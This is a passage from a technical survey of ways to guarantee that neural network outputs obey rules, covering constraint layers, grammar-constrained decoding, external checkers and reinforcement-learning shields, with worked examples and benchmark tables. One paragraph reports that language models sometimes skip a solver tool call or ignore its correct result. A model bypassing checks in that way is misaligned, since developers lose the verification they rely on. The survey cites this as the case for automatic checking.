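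Ahmed and colleagues also drop the assumption that labels are independent. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and must be exactly one of them. To match those chances, a network with independent labels has to give each label a probability of 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for "both" and 0.25 for "neither". Their layer can give 0.5 to each of the two real possibilities. It represents q as a circuit of additions and multiplications whose weights depend on the input, and c as a circuit like the ones used for semantic loss. If both circuits split up the labels in compatible ways, the layer can multiply them and compute Z in time proportional to the size of the resulting circuit, which can be very large.

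The rules can be any formula of propositional logic, and they can refer to the input. In a route-finding task, for example, they can restrict the path to the connections in the given graph. Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on label hierarchies, route-finding and preference rankings. They report no violations of the rules and higher accuracy than competing methods, often by a wide margin.

### One variable at a time

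The layer in *Casper* avoids computing a probability for every combination. The developer puts the output variables in a fixed order, and the layer gives each variable in turn the highest-scoring value that the rules still permit. If the order is crossing, pedestrian, cyclist, the layer first chooses "crossing" at 0.60 and then "not a pedestrian" at 0.55. The crossing rule then permits only "cyclist" for the last variable, so the output is "crossing, cyclist".

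With more rules, this procedure could reach a dead end. Suppose the developer adds a rule that a cyclist never counts as crossing. After "crossing, not a pedestrian", the original rule requires a cyclist and the new one forbids it. Casper prevents this with a compilation step that runs once, before the layer processes any input. The step starts from the last variable and looks for rules that could together leave it without a permitted value:

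¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist

¬Crossing ∨ ¬Cyclist

Resolution, a standard rule of inference, removes the conflicting parts and joins what remains:

¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian

This clause follows from the other two and doesn't mention cyclists, so the layer can apply it one step earlier. The compilation then does the same for the pedestrian variable and finally the crossing variable. At test time, choosing "crossing" now forces "pedestrian", and the layer no longer reaches the dead end.

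The proof that the final assignment obeys every rule uses the same idea. Suppose the choices so far satisfy all the compiled clauses about them, but no value remains for the next variable. Then some clauses not yet satisfied by those choices require incompatible values for that variable. The compilation has already combined the remaining parts of these clauses into a clause about the earlier variables, which the choices so far violate. This contradicts the starting assumption, so at least one value always remains. Repeating the argument for each variable gives a complete assignment that satisfies all the rules.

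When the network's preferred value is not permitted, the layer changes the probabilities as well as the label. *Casper* describes this as a projection, a move to the nearest set of probabilities in which a permitted value ranks first. If a shape must be yellow but the network gives yellow 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, the layer averages 0.3 and 0.5, then puts yellow ahead by a small margin. With a margin of 0.01, yellow gets 0.405 and the other colours get 0.395 and 0.2.

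Finding the nearest point exactly requires sorting the values, so Casper uses a faster formula that sometimes changes the probabilities more than necessary. The paper proves that the exact and faster versions always select the same label, the permitted one with the highest original score. The adjusted probabilities therefore matter for training rather than for the final answer.

However, the order of the variables affects the answer. With only the crossing rule, the order crossing, cyclist, pedestrian gives "crossing, pedestrian", while pedestrian, cyclist, crossing gives no labels. Both outputs are admissible, but only "crossing, pedestrian" is the most probable admissible combination. Because Casper fixes one variable at a time, it is not guaranteed to find that combination.

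### How Casper performed

*Casper* reports tests on three tasks, with each method limited to five seconds per training example. One task is to find the path with the lowest total terrain weight across a map from the computer game Warcraft II, given only a picture of the map. A valid path is connected, stays on the grid and reaches the opposite corner.

In the table, ResNet-18 is a standard image network that the other methods build on. CCN+ is a 2024 successor to CCN. DeepSoftLog and CTSketch use approximate logical reasoning, which makes them faster but doesn't guarantee that their outputs obey the rules.

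| Method | Valid, 12×12 (%) | Cheapest, 12×12 (%) | Valid, 30×30 (%) | Cheapest, 30×30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3 | 65.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| CTSketch | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| Casper | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
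| Casper in training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Casper at test time only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |

On the larger maps, Casper always produced valid paths. The two approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, no better than the plain network, and every other exact method timed out. But only about one in eight of Casper's valid paths had the lowest total weight.

These figures also depend on how the experiment was set up. The rules allow a walk from cell to cell to revisit cells, so the researchers deleted any loops before scoring each method. They also left out systems that estimate the cost of each tile and pass the costs to a shortest-path algorithm, which would also return a connected path. They regard this as a different task because the algorithm, rather than the network, finds the route. Ahmed and colleagues had already run their own layer on Warcraft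 maps, so the layer's time-out here is probably due as much to the time limit and the way this test encodes a path as to the method itself.

The last two rows help show whether a network has to train with its constraint layer. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz argue that it should. In this test, however, nearly all of the benefit came from enforcing the constraints at test time. Adding Casper to a trained network gave almost the same results as training with it. Networks that trained with Casper but ran without it were about as unreliable as ordinary networks on the smaller maps, and only slightly more reliable on the larger ones.

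The handwritten-digit task tests how well the methods scale. The network reads a set of digits and reports their total, and the rule requires the total to match the digits. The other exact methods could add two digits but timed out at 16. Casper reached 1,024 digits, taking 240 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 239 for CTSketch and 996 for A-NeSI, which are both approximate methods. Casper was also more accurate than both from 16 digits upwards.

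Even so, a network that reads 99.5% of single digits correctly would read all 1,024 correctly only about 0.6% of the time, so the result at that size shows that the layer is fast, but not that the totals are right. Casper was also less accurate than DeepSoftLog at adding two 100-digit numbers (13.8% against 28.0%), although DeepSoftLog timed out on 256-digit numbers.

The Sudoku test used 10,000 puzzles with handwritten clues. One network read the clues, and a second completed the grid. A third blanked out cells that looked unreliable, and a conventional logic program refilled them. With Casper added to the second network, 66.0% of the grids were completely correct at that stage, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch and 18.9% for A-NeSI. When a language model replaced the second network, Casper reached 65.3% and the others about 25%.

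After the logic program had run, the lead was much smaller, at 84.7% against 81.0% for CTSketch, or 81.8% against 80.0% with the language model. Casper also applied the rule against repeated digits separately to each row, column and box. Every cell belongs to three of these groups, so correcting one can create a repetition in another. In this set-up, the guarantee for a single group doesn't extend to the whole grid.

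### What each guarantee covers

Each proof applies only to certain rules, and only if the developer reads the output in a particular way.

| Layer | Rules it accepts | How to read the output | Condition on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy layer | "Every A is a B" | One threshold for all labels, at any level | No cycles |
| CCN | If-then rules that conclude a label is present | A threshold of 0.5, with "not" as 1 minus the score | Stratified |
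| MultiplexNet | Linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" | The value from a single branch | At least one alternative is possible |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | Any propositional formula | The most probable whole combination | At least one admissible combination has a probability above zero |
| Casper | Any propositional rules about variables with a finite list of values | The highest-scoring value of each variable | Consistent |

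It is easy to lose the guarantee by reading the output incorrectly. With a probabilistic layer, a developer might compute a separate probability for each label and apply a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the network gives crossing 0.8 and the other two labels 0.3 each. After the layer removes the forbidden combination, crossing alone, the probabilities are 0.67 for crossing and 0.49 for each of the others. The threshold then selects crossing alone, which breaks the rule. MultiplexNet loses its guarantee if someone averages its branches. If a value must be at least 2 or at most −2, branch outputs of 3.31 and −2.31 are both valid, but their average of 0.5 is not.

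CCN's definitions leave a small gap at the threshold. If crossing scores 0.60 and pedestrian exactly 0.5, the layer raises cyclist from 0.40 to 0.5. A label counts as present only when its score is above 0.5, so the prediction is again "crossing" alone. Counting a label as present when its score is exactly 0.5 closes the gap.

If the rules contradict each other, no output can satisfy them. Casper's compilation step detects this and reports it before the layer runs. A Semantic Probabilistic Layer would have to divide by zero. Rules that refer to the input can also be impossible to satisfy for particular inputs, for instance when a path has to follow the connections in a graph that has no route to the goal. CCN's rules can't contradict each other, because each one concludes that some label is present, so an object with every label would satisfy them all.

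A consistent set of rules can still be wrong for a particular situation. Hoernle and colleagues warn that a system may sometimes have to do something undesirable to avoid a worse outcome, and a layer that guarantees the rule would prevent that action. They still think experts should set the boundaries, so that developers can design and test for the worst cases they know about.

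## Enforcing rules on numerical outputs and on generated text

Layers that enforce logical rules on labels choose among a finite number of label combinations. Many networks instead output quantities, such as a robot's speed and turning rate, and language models output text. A layer can correct a quantity by moving it to a nearby value that obeys the rule. For text, a program restricts which word or word fragment the model can write next.

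### One linear rule

Suppose a network sets the power levels y₁ and y₂ of two motors that share a supply, and their total may not exceed 4. The network outputs (3, 2), which breaks the rule because the total is 5. A linear rule like this has the form a·y ≤ b, where a·y multiplies each output by its coefficient in a and adds the results. Here a is (1, 1) and b is 4.

The allowed outputs lie on one side of a line. The shortest way from a point to a line is perpendicular to it, and a points in that direction, so the nearest allowed output is y − t × a for some number t. For the corrected output to lie exactly on the line, a·y − t × ‖a‖² must equal b, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This gives t = (a·y − b) / ‖a‖². An output that already obeys the rule should stay where it is, so the full formula replaces a negative excess with zero:

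y′ = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

For the motors, the excess is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts 0.5 from each output and returns (2.5, 1.5). This operation, called a projection, takes a few steps of arithmetic, and the network can be trained with the layer in place. The values in a and b can depend on the input, for example when the supply limit falls as a battery drains.

### Several rules at once

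A second rule makes the problem harder. If the second motor's power must be at least 2, the corrected output (2.5, 1.5) breaks the new rule. Raising y₂ back to 2 gives (2.5, 2), which exceeds the supply limit by 0.5. Repeating both corrections gives (2.25, 2), then (2.125, 2). Each round halves the excess but never removes it, so after ten rounds the total is still about 0.001 too high.

In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) object to earlier iterative methods because these don't guarantee that the constraints hold after any fixed number of steps. One of these methods, DC3, reduces violations through repeated small corrections, and the developer has to tune their number and size. HardNet++ is also iterative, and it guarantees the constraints only to within a small tolerance. A developer could run such a method until a check finds no violation, but then the running time has no fixed limit.

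HardNet corrects all the rules in one step. It writes them as l ≤ A·y ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one rule and l and u hold the lower and upper limits. The output of the layer is

y′ = y + A⁺ × [max(0, l − A·y) − max(0, A·y − u)]

For the matrix A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, the product A × A⁺ is the identity, the matrix equivalent of 1. Multiplying both sides of the formula by A therefore shows that any quantity outside its limits moves exactly to the limit it broke, while every other quantity in the rules keeps its value. For the motors, the total drops to 4 and y₂ stays at 2, so the output is (2, 2).

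HardNet's output isn't always the nearest admissible one. If the second motor needed only a power of 1, (2.5, 1.5) would satisfy both rules, but HardNet would still return (2, 2) because it keeps y₂ fixed.

The proof requires that, for every input, some output satisfies all the rules, and that no row of A is a linear combination of the others. The second condition means that A cannot have more rows than the network has outputs. Adding the rule y₁ ≥ 0 to the two motor rules would violate this condition.

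CAffNet removes the second condition. It relies on the fact that each corner of a two-dimensional region with straight edges is the meeting point of two edges, however many edges the region has. Zhao and colleagues therefore take every set of rules no larger than the number of outputs and compute a point at which those rules hold exactly. They discard the points that break any other rule and return the one nearest to the network's original output. If the rules are consistent, at least one point remains.

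With the three motor rules, there are six sets to try. Projecting (3, 2) onto the supply limit alone gives (2.5, 1.5), which breaks the minimum for y₂. Combining the supply limit with that minimum gives (2, 2), which obeys all three rules and is the nearest of the remaining points to (3, 2). When a set of rules defines an edge rather than a corner, a second trained network can move the point along the edge to improve performance on the task.

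The number of sets grows quickly. With 20 rules and 10 outputs, there are more than 600,000. Zhao and colleagues offer a reduced version that tries only single rules and the largest sets, but that still leaves almost 185,000 sets.

Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, avoid projection by starting from a point known to be inside the allowed region. The network chooses a direction and a number between 0 and 1, and the layer moves that fraction of the way to the first boundary in that direction. From (1, 1) in the direction (2, 1), the supply limit allows a step of 2/3, so a fraction of 0.5 gives (1.67, 1.33). Computation time is proportional to the number of outputs times the number of rules, and a version for quadratic rules is almost as simple. One advantage is that outputs can lie anywhere in the region, whereas projection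 puts every corrected output on the boundary, which Konstantinov and Utkin think can make training harder. But when the rules change with the input, the method may need a new starting point each time, a difficulty Min and Azizan raise about this type of layer.

### What the numerical layers prove and achieve

A layer could satisfy any rule by always returning the same safe value, but this would make the network useless. Both HardNet and CAffNet therefore come with a proof that if ordinary networks can approximate a rule-abiding function as closely as desired, networks with the layer can too. HardNet's proof shows that the layer can increase the distance between the network's output and a rule-abiding target only by a limited factor, so the corrected output is accurate if the underlying network is accurate enough. The proofs don't guarantee that training will find such a network.

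Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a curve that had to stay out of certain regions. They trained it on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 but tested it between −2 and 2, so 40% of the test range lay outside the training data. In a second test, a simulated vehicle had to reach its goal efficiently while avoiding two obstacles. The vehicle's violation figures are totals over a whole journey.

| Method | Curve: squared error | Curve: largest violation | Vehicle: cost | Vehicle: largest violation |
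|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 422 | 157.6 |
| Penalty in training | 2.36 | 3.70 | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 519 | 0 |
| Conventional controller with safety correction | – | – | 948 | 0 |

The penalty produced a worse curve than ordinary training did, while the rules built into HardNet still held on inputs absent from its training data. On the vehicle task, HardNet's cost was 8% higher than the penalty method's. The penalty method's example journey also appeared to miss the obstacles, but it broke the safety rules, which require more distance than is needed to avoid a collision.

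A third test shows that iterative correction can work. The networks had to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. Neither HardNet nor DC3 had any measurable violations. HardNet came within about 1% of a conventional solver's result and DC3 within about 12%. HardNet took 6.7 milliseconds on the test set, while the solver took 1,182 milliseconds.

Zhao and colleagues ran similar tests with more constraints than outputs, where HardNet's proof doesn't apply. On small optimisation problems, HardNet narrowly failed to satisfy almost every equation, while CAffNet satisfied them all. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds to solve 1,000 problems, compared with 25.7 seconds for a conventional solver and less than 0.002 seconds for HardNet. In a robot simulation, HardNet and a network trained with a penalty each broke 2.6% of the constraints and hit obstacles. CAffNet broke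 none, but its average objective value (lower is better) was nearly double HardNet's.

The robot test also helps show whether a network has to train with its constraint layer. In Casper's test on game maps, adding the layer only at test time worked almost as well as training with it. But when Zhao and colleagues added their projection to an already trained network, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. The projection keeps the robot out of an obstacle but doesn't plan a route around it, and the network can learn such a route only if it trains with the projection in place.

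### Restricting the next token

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model draws one. In principle, a developer could remove the probability of all forbidden texts at once, as the Semantic Probabilistic Layer does for labels. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes this as generally impractical because it requires computing the total probability of all the valid ways to finish the text. Constrained decoding instead removes the probability of forbidden tokens at each step.

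OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data in named fields. The developer supplies a schema, which specifies the fields and the type of value each may contain. The simplest example requires one field, called "value", that holds a number.

1. A program converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that build valid text out of parts, which may contain further parts.
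2. A parser tracks the position of the text so far within the grammar.
3. The program lists every token that could come next and still leave some valid way to finish. At the start, an opening curly brace is on the list. Once the text reads `{"val`, it isn't.
4. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and draws a token.
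5. The last three steps repeat until the text is complete, and only then may the model stop.

Step 3 is complicated because a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. For example, the operator "bvand" may be split into several tokens, and after "bv" the parser still has to allow for "bvor" and "bvlshr". *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds up this step by working out in advance which sequences of symbols the model's tokens can produce.

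Context-free grammars can handle brackets nested to any depth, but the finite-state machines that many tools use can't, because they have a fixed number of states. Both approaches need the model's probabilities at every step. OpenAI's interface didn't provide these when *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) appeared, so outside developers couldn't apply the method to its models.

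The argument for the guarantee resembles the one for Casper. Every permitted token leaves at least one valid way to finish the text, and the model can stop only at a valid end. Any finished text therefore conforms to the grammar, whatever the model's weights are.

### Where the guarantee lapses

The guarantee doesn't cover text that stops early. If the model reaches a length limit in the middle of a field, the output is valid so far but incomplete. OpenAI also lets its models refuse unsafe requests, and a refusal doesn't follow the schema. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, whose examples use the later model GPT-5.6, still lists both as exceptions. For rules that a finite-state machine can express, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) addresses length limits by guaranteeing that the text satisfies the constraint within any given number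 of tokens.

Grammars and schemas can't express some rules. Standard JSON Schema can require a five-year and a ten-year diabetes risk to be numbers between 0 and 1, but it can't require the ten-year risk to be at least as high as the five-year risk. A context-free grammar can't ensure that a program defines every variable before using it. Some researchers go beyond grammars and schemas by consulting a logic solver during decoding, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) lists under complex constraints.

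Commercial services also support only part of the JSON Schema standard. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from long documents. All three rejected some schemas. For company filings with a 369-field schema, none of the outputs were valid, even in structured mode. Structured mode sometimes lowered the share of valid outputs, probably because large, deeply nested schemas exceed what these services were designed for.

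The result also depends on how closely the grammar fits the task. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a grammar built from each task's schema produced significantly better results than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no grammar.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking checks whether a valid ending exists, but ignores how probable it is. Suppose a text can begin with token A, at a probability of 0.9, or token B, at 0.1. After A, only 1% of the model's probability goes to valid continuations. After B, every continuation is valid. Without a mask, the model would produce a valid text beginning with A with a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and a valid text beginning with B with a probability of 0.1. Among valid texts, the share that begin with A is

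0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 8%

With masking, 90% of outputs begin with A, because both tokens are legal first tokens and the mask doesn't change their probabilities. After drawing A, the decoder can't go back and has to choose from the 1% of continuations that are valid. The output is valid, but starting with A is rare among the valid texts the model would write without the mask.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 17 valid strings, which are 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each digit, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, half of all outputs are 00000, because a first digit of 0 leaves only one valid way to finish.

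Casper's layer has a similar weakness, since it also fixes one variable at a time. Both methods still guarantee valid output, but the distortion affects which valid output they produce, and therefore how often it is right.

### Sampling methods that correct the distortion

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model generates texts without a mask until one is valid. This gives exactly the right probabilities, but the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the probability of a valid text, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes. That is about nine attempts in the example with A and B, and a million if the probability of a valid text is one in a million.

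A decoder could get the right probabilities in a single attempt by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the token leads to a valid text, which would give 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 1 for B. But that chance is hard to compute. ASAp, a method from 2024, initially treats every token the mask allows as certain to lead to a valid text. Whenever a sample reaches a dead end, ASAp records it and subtracts its probability from the tokens that led there, so the estimates improve with each sample. But ASAp can subtract an error only after sampling it, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

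Two other families of methods keep the mask and correct for its effect afterwards. Both use a weight for each text, calculated by multiplying together the shares of probability that the mask leaves in place at each step. If the mask removes 99% of the probability immediately after A and none elsewhere, the weight is 0.01 for texts that begin with A and 1 for texts that begin with B.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one valid text and repeatedly proposes a replacement. In the simplest version, the decoder generates each proposal from scratch under the mask. The method always accepts a change from an A text to a B text, but accepts the reverse change only 1% of the time. Over many steps, the share of A texts settles at the correct 8%. Every intermediate text is valid, so stopping early affects the probabilities,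 but the output still obeys the rules.

Sequential Monte Carlo, the approach in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), writes many drafts in parallel. If it writes 1,000 drafts, about 900 begin with A. After the next token, those drafts have a combined weight of 9, compared with 100 for the drafts that begin with B. The program then draws a new set of 1,000 drafts in proportion to the weights, copying some and dropping others, and about 83 of these begin with A. With only five drafts, there's a good chance that none begins with B, and resampling can't add one. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* reduces the number of drafts needed by using a simpler probabilistic model to look ahead.

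Özgü and colleagues learn the correction in advance. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 texts from the model without a mask and record which are valid. They then train a small model to predict, from the parser's position and the next token, how likely the text is to end up valid. The decoder multiplies the masked probabilities by this prediction. A poor prediction can't produce an invalid text, because the mask still applies.

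The method, SHIM, was tested on 14 grammars for a bit-manipulation language, using a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Its probabilities were four to five times closer to the correct ones than those of plain masking. Its fastest full version took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp's probabilities were further from the correct ones than masking's, though it had only 100 samples per grammar to learn from. On database queries, SHIM's results were mixed, and plain masking was the best method for one of the four queries. ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single query with the full grammar.

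*GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards good complete texts, so the weights can adapt to the restricted choices. It aims to improve the outputs rather than match the original model's probabilities.

### Compliance with training and with enforcement

On 6 August 2024, OpenAI published results comparing training with enforcement. On its own test of complex schemas, an older model, GPT-4, scored below 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand such schemas, scored 93%. OpenAI said this was not reliable enough for developers to build robust applications. Adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%.

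In later tests by others, most models gained more than these 7 percentage points from enforcement, but one did worse with it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) gave three models the schema in the prompt, then repeated the test with the provider also enforcing the schema. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six openly available models on four formats, including JSON and LaTeX.

| Test | Source | Valid without enforcement (%) | Valid with enforcement (%) |
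|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, complex schemas | OpenAI | 93 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, audio sources | *The Structured Output Benchmark* | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, audio sources | *The Structured Output Benchmark* | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4, audio sources | *The Structured Output Benchmark* | 86.9 | 80.8 |
| Six open models, four formats | *The Format Tax* | 55.7 | 92.2 |

None of the newer figures reaches 100%, although the method guarantees validity for every text that finishes. Possible reasons include length limits and providers' partial support for schemas. The audio test had only 115 items, so the drop for GPT-5.4 amounts to about seven outputs. Even so, a developer who relies on a provider's structured mode needs to check that each output is complete and valid.

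Valid outputs also often contain wrong values. In the audio test, enforcement changed the share of correct values by no more than 3.3 percentage points, and that share never exceeded 27%. In the benchmark's main comparison of 21 models, every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in tool calls, in which a model outputs the name and arguments of a function for another program to run. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, enforcing the schema raised the share of correctly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points, but the share with the right function and arguments rose by only 5.5 points. Llama and Mistral models already formatted every call correctly, and enforcement didn't change their share of correct calls.

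## The case for checking the network from outside

If an external checker tests every output, the network can be unreliable. Its errors slow the system down, because the system has to replace each rejected output, but they don't reach the user. Kong and colleagues set a requirement for the whole system, called the certification invariant, that no output leaves without passing a symbolic check. The requirement doesn't depend on how the network works, so a developer can swap in a newer network without a new proof.

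### Propose, check, solve

Kong and colleagues combine a network that proposes answers, an external checker and a conventional solver.

1. The network receives the input and proposes an answer.
2. The checker tests the answer against the rules. If it satisfies all of them, the system returns it.
3. Otherwise, the checker lists the violations, for example that two cells in row 3 of a Sudoku both contain a 5. The system adds this list to the network's input, and the network tries again with the same weights.
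4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system gives the original input to the solver and returns the solver's answer.

The form of the feedback depends on the network. A language model gets the list of violations in its prompt, while a network that works on graphs can get marks on the nodes that break a rule.

An answer can leave the system only at step 2, after the checker passes it, or at step 4, where the solver returns it. If both programs are sound, meaning that they never pass or return an inadmissible answer, the system never emits one, however bad the network is. The solver must also be complete, which means that it finds an answer whenever one exists and otherwise proves that none exists.

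Checking a Sudoku grid takes less than a microsecond, while a network takes about 10 milliseconds to fill it in, so the check adds almost no time. But Sudoku is a poor example of why the network is useful. Tdoku, a conventional solver, needs only about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, so calling it first would be more than 200 times faster than using the network. The network is useful when the solver is slow or can't read the input, such as a photograph of a puzzle. With a photograph, the checker tests the digits that the network read, which may not be the ones on the page.

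### What the scheme needs

Kong and colleagues' three conditions are that people can write the rules down, that checking them takes little computation, and that breaking them has serious consequences. They also discuss cases that only partly fit. In drug discovery, for example, a checker can enforce the rules about how many bonds each atom forms while a network estimates toxicity, so the guarantee covers only the bond rules.

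If a full check is slow, the system can run faster tests first. For a computer program, it can check the syntax and data types before the full logical analysis, so many faulty candidates fail early. If the full check runs out of time, Kong and colleagues propose returning a safe template. This gives the system a third way to finish, which their proof doesn't cover. The guarantee holds only if someone has shown in advance that the template obeys the rules wherever the system might use it.

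They also cite results from three other fields, where "success" means, respectively, a program that passes the benchmark's tests, a route that meets every constraint, and a completed proof.

| Task | Checker | Success without the loop (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, GPT-4 in 2023 | Tests that the model writes itself | 80 | 91 |
| Routes to 100 customers with time windows | Feasibility check | 61.78 | 99.97 |
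| Mathematical theorems | Lean, a proof checker | about 53 | 95.08 |

None of these systems reaches 100%, and the reasons differ. A program can pass tests written by the same model and still be wrong, so the tests aren't a sound checker. The routing system improves its routes over ten rounds but has no complete solver to fall back on. A check would catch the remaining 3 bad routes in 10,000, but the delivery company would still need a route. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so the remaining theorems have no proof rather than a wrong one. The two theorem results also come from different models, so the checker doesn't account for the whole difference between them.

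### Checks that the network can avoid

Many language models can already call a solver as a tool. Kong and colleagues object that the call is left to the model. They cite cases in which a model answers without calling the tool, mistranslates the problem into the solver's language, or receives a correct result and doesn't use it. A checker that runs automatically on every output prevents a model from skipping the check or overriding it. But the checker can't correct a mistranslation if the model also wrote the checker's rules.

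Replacing the checker with another learned model would weaken the guarantee, because that model would accept some wrong answers. The same problem arises when a network decides which parts of an answer need checking. In *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2023), Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues trained one network to solve a task and another to find its likely mistakes. Their system deletes the suspect parts and asks a symbolic solver to fill them in. This saves computation, and on Sudoku puzzles given as images it handled noise better than passing the digits straight to a solver. But if the second network overlooks a mistake, the solver has to treat it as correct, and if two overlooked cells contradict each other, the solver can't return a valid grid. A final check of the whole grid would catch this failure.

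### Shields for sequences of actions

An external checker for a controller has to look ahead, because an action can obey every rule now and still leave no permitted action a few seconds later. A checker that does this is called a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

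One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, it must leave the valve that way for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1 litre per second.

Suppose the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, which breaks no rule. If nobody draws water, the level can reach 96 litres after one second and 98 after two. The controller then has no safe action, because keeping the valve open could fill the tank to 100 litres and closing it would break the three-second rule. From 93 litres, the level can reach only 99 before the valve may close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the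 valve may reopen.

The shield finds these limits by working backwards through a model of the tank:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule, such as a level of 100 litres.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. One of these is 98 litres with the valve open for two seconds.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states. The next round marks 96 litres with the valve open for one second.

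The shield permits an action only if every outcome the model allows is an unmarked state. A tank with 94 litres and a closed valve stays unmarked because the controller can leave the valve closed, and the shield forbids only opening it.

Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, since step 2 would otherwise have marked it. A system that starts in an unmarked state can therefore always continue and never breaks a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the model allows a violation afterward no matter what the agent does next.

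A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose and replace any forbidden choice. Replacement also works for a trained agent that has no information about the shield. With either method, the guarantee applies to the agent and shield together, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit. With replacement, the shield has to stay in place after training. Penalising the agent for forbidden choices doesn't ensure that it stops making them, and an agent that gets the replacement action's reward has no incentive to stop.

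### How shielded agents performed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. Its shield relied only on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and took two seconds to compute. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of the experiment, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's performance did not change.

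A shield can also affect what the agent learns. In one grid world, most shielded agents settled on a path that wasn't the best. The agent that found the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield overruled it.

The Seaquest shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception as well as the environment.

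*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar experiment with an agent crossing slippery ground next to lava. The researchers trained it with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield. The shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

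### When some risk is unavoidable

On slippery ground, almost any action might lead to an accident. A shield that blocks every action with even a small risk of one may leave the agent with very little to do, so developers often limit the total risk instead. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that, unlike the original design, such a shield can't both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone.

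Suppose a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut that always causes a crash and a detour that never does. The crash probability must not exceed 0.5. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one corridor, whether left or right, is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always crashes.

When a robot is about to take the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right corridor. Blocking the shortcut interferes with an acceptable robot. But if the shield permits the left shortcut and, by the same reasoning, the right one, it lets through the robot that always crashes. Heck and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1.

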